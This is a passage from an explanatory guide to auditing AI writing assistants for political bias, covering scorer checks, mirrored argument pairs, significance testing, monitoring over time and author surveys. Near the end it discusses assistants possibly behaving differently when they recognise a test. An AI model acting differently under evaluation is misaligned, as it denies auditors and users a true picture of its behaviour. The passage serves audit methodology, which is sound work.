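A scorer that works for one kind of text may fail on another. Tsirtsis and colleagues tried to reuse their tweet classifiers on Grok's explanations but gave up, because the classifiers were trained only to distinguish "for" from "against" and many of the explanations were neutral. An auditor can test a scorer on edits with known effects. Correcting "cant" to "can't" should not change the score, and changing "will" to "could" should lower the measured strength by about the same amount on both sides. If that second edit lowers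 the score more in columns for free buses than in columns against them, the scorer would show a difference between the sides even when the assistant edits both the same way. Using two scorers from different developers also helps, though both may lean the same way.

Mirrored pairs are difficult to write. Suppose the mirror of the car park argument is that the council needs the fares because they raise as much in a year as the new buses cost. It contains the same mistake, but the mistake is less serious because losing a year's fares could delay the purchase. An assistant would therefore have some justification for flagging only the car park argument. Before using a pair, the auditor should show it to human critics from both camps and discard it if they find one version easier to fault.

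Filling in a template does not solve the problem, because the test may then compare a real position with an invented one. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, points out that *IssueBench* produces positions such as "climate change is good", which hardly anybody holds. Opponents of climate policy mostly argue that the problem is exaggerated or the remedies too expensive.

An auditor who runs enough tests is likely to find a bias even in a fair assistant. Ten questions and three editing tasks give thirty tests. If the assistant is perfectly fair and the tests are independent, there is a 79 per cent chance that at least one will be significant at the 5 per cent level. It's better to name one main result in advance, such as the signed drift across all ten questions when the assistant polishes, and to treat the rest as leads for another audit. Testing each of the ten questions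 properly would require a stricter level of 0.5 per cent, which raises the number of drafts per question from 441 to about 750.

Stricter significance levels can also make an assistant look better than it is. Liu and colleagues tested whether each model's results were compatible with perfect preservation of stance, and widened their margins of error because they were testing 112 propositions. Wider margins make it easier for a model to pass, which strengthens their finding that most models usually failed. The same correction would weaken an audit that found no steering.

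Results also go out of date. *IssueBench* appeared in its final form in April 2026, but most of the models it tested date from 2024. Developers can also change a model or its instructions without renaming the product. An auditor can set aside perhaps a hundred drafts, run them through the assistant every month and repeat the full audit if the results change sharply. A hundred drafts will reveal only a large change, of about 0.04 with the standard deviation used above. The auditor can publish the method and scoring rules from the start but should keep these drafts private, because a developer could train a model on published ones.

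Finally, an assistant may behave differently if it recognises a test. Chalkidis had three people and three models rank sets of prompts by how likely a real person was to have typed them. Each set contained one prompt from real chat logs, one made from a template and one written by Claude Opus 4.8.

| Kind of prompt | Ranked most realistic by people | Ranked most realistic by models |
|---|---|---|
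| Real | 39.2% | 39.5% |
| Template | 24.7% | 15.5% |
| Written by a model | 36.1% | 45.0% |

Models noticed the templates more readily than people did and agreed with one another much more. Chalkidis did not test whether a model answers a template differently when it recognises it. In a separate comparison, templates and model-written prompts gave systematically different estimates of the same model's stance, especially when the prompt was meant to be neutral. Chalkidis attributes the difference to the wording placed in the templates, which nudged the answers, but it could also have arisen because the model recognised the templates.

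The best protection against an assistant recognising the test is to use real drafts, typing errors included, sent from ordinary accounts over several weeks. The mirrored pairs will always look a little artificial. If an assistant is even-handed on the pairs but not on carefully matched real drafts, it may have recognised the pairs, or the real drafts may differ in a way the matching missed.

### When the authors need testing too

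Comparing texts is enough to check whether an assistant changes what authors publish. If the assistant might also change what they believe, as in the autocomplete trials, the auditor has to survey the authors, because a column written with suggestions has no earlier draft to compare it with. The auditor also needs a survey if the assistant criticises one side more, because the flag gap shows that authors received unequal objections but not whether the objections persuaded them.

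In a trial of this kind, auditors would survey authors some weeks beforehand, hiding the relevant question among others. They would then randomly assign each author to revise a draft alone, with the assistant's edits, or with its criticism, and survey them all again immediately afterwards and a month later. The group that works alone is essential because revising a column for an hour might harden anyone's opinion.

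Such trials need many people. The first autocomplete experiment shifted attitudes by about 0.2 standard deviations, and detecting a shift of that size takes about 390 authors in each group. An ordinary assistant that hasn't been told to take a side probably has a weaker effect, and detecting a shift half as large would take almost 1,600 per group. Testing the ordinary product would still be better than testing one with an exaggerated slant. A slanted assistant may also change participants' opinions in ways that a later explanation won't undo.

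Even a clear shift needs interpreting, since authors may have changed their minds for good reasons. *DeliberationBench* (2026) offers one possible standard. It compares how models move people's views in a randomised experiment with how views moved in four large American deliberative polls, in which small groups of citizens discussed proposals together. A model's influence looks less worrying if it moves people in the same direction as careful discussion did. The benchmark covers 65 proposals on democratic reform, climate and energy, and AI, so applying it to another topic, such as bus fares, would require a deliberative poll on that topic. It also can't show whether authors wanted to be persuaded, so a trial should report those who asked for objections separately from those who asked only for a polish.
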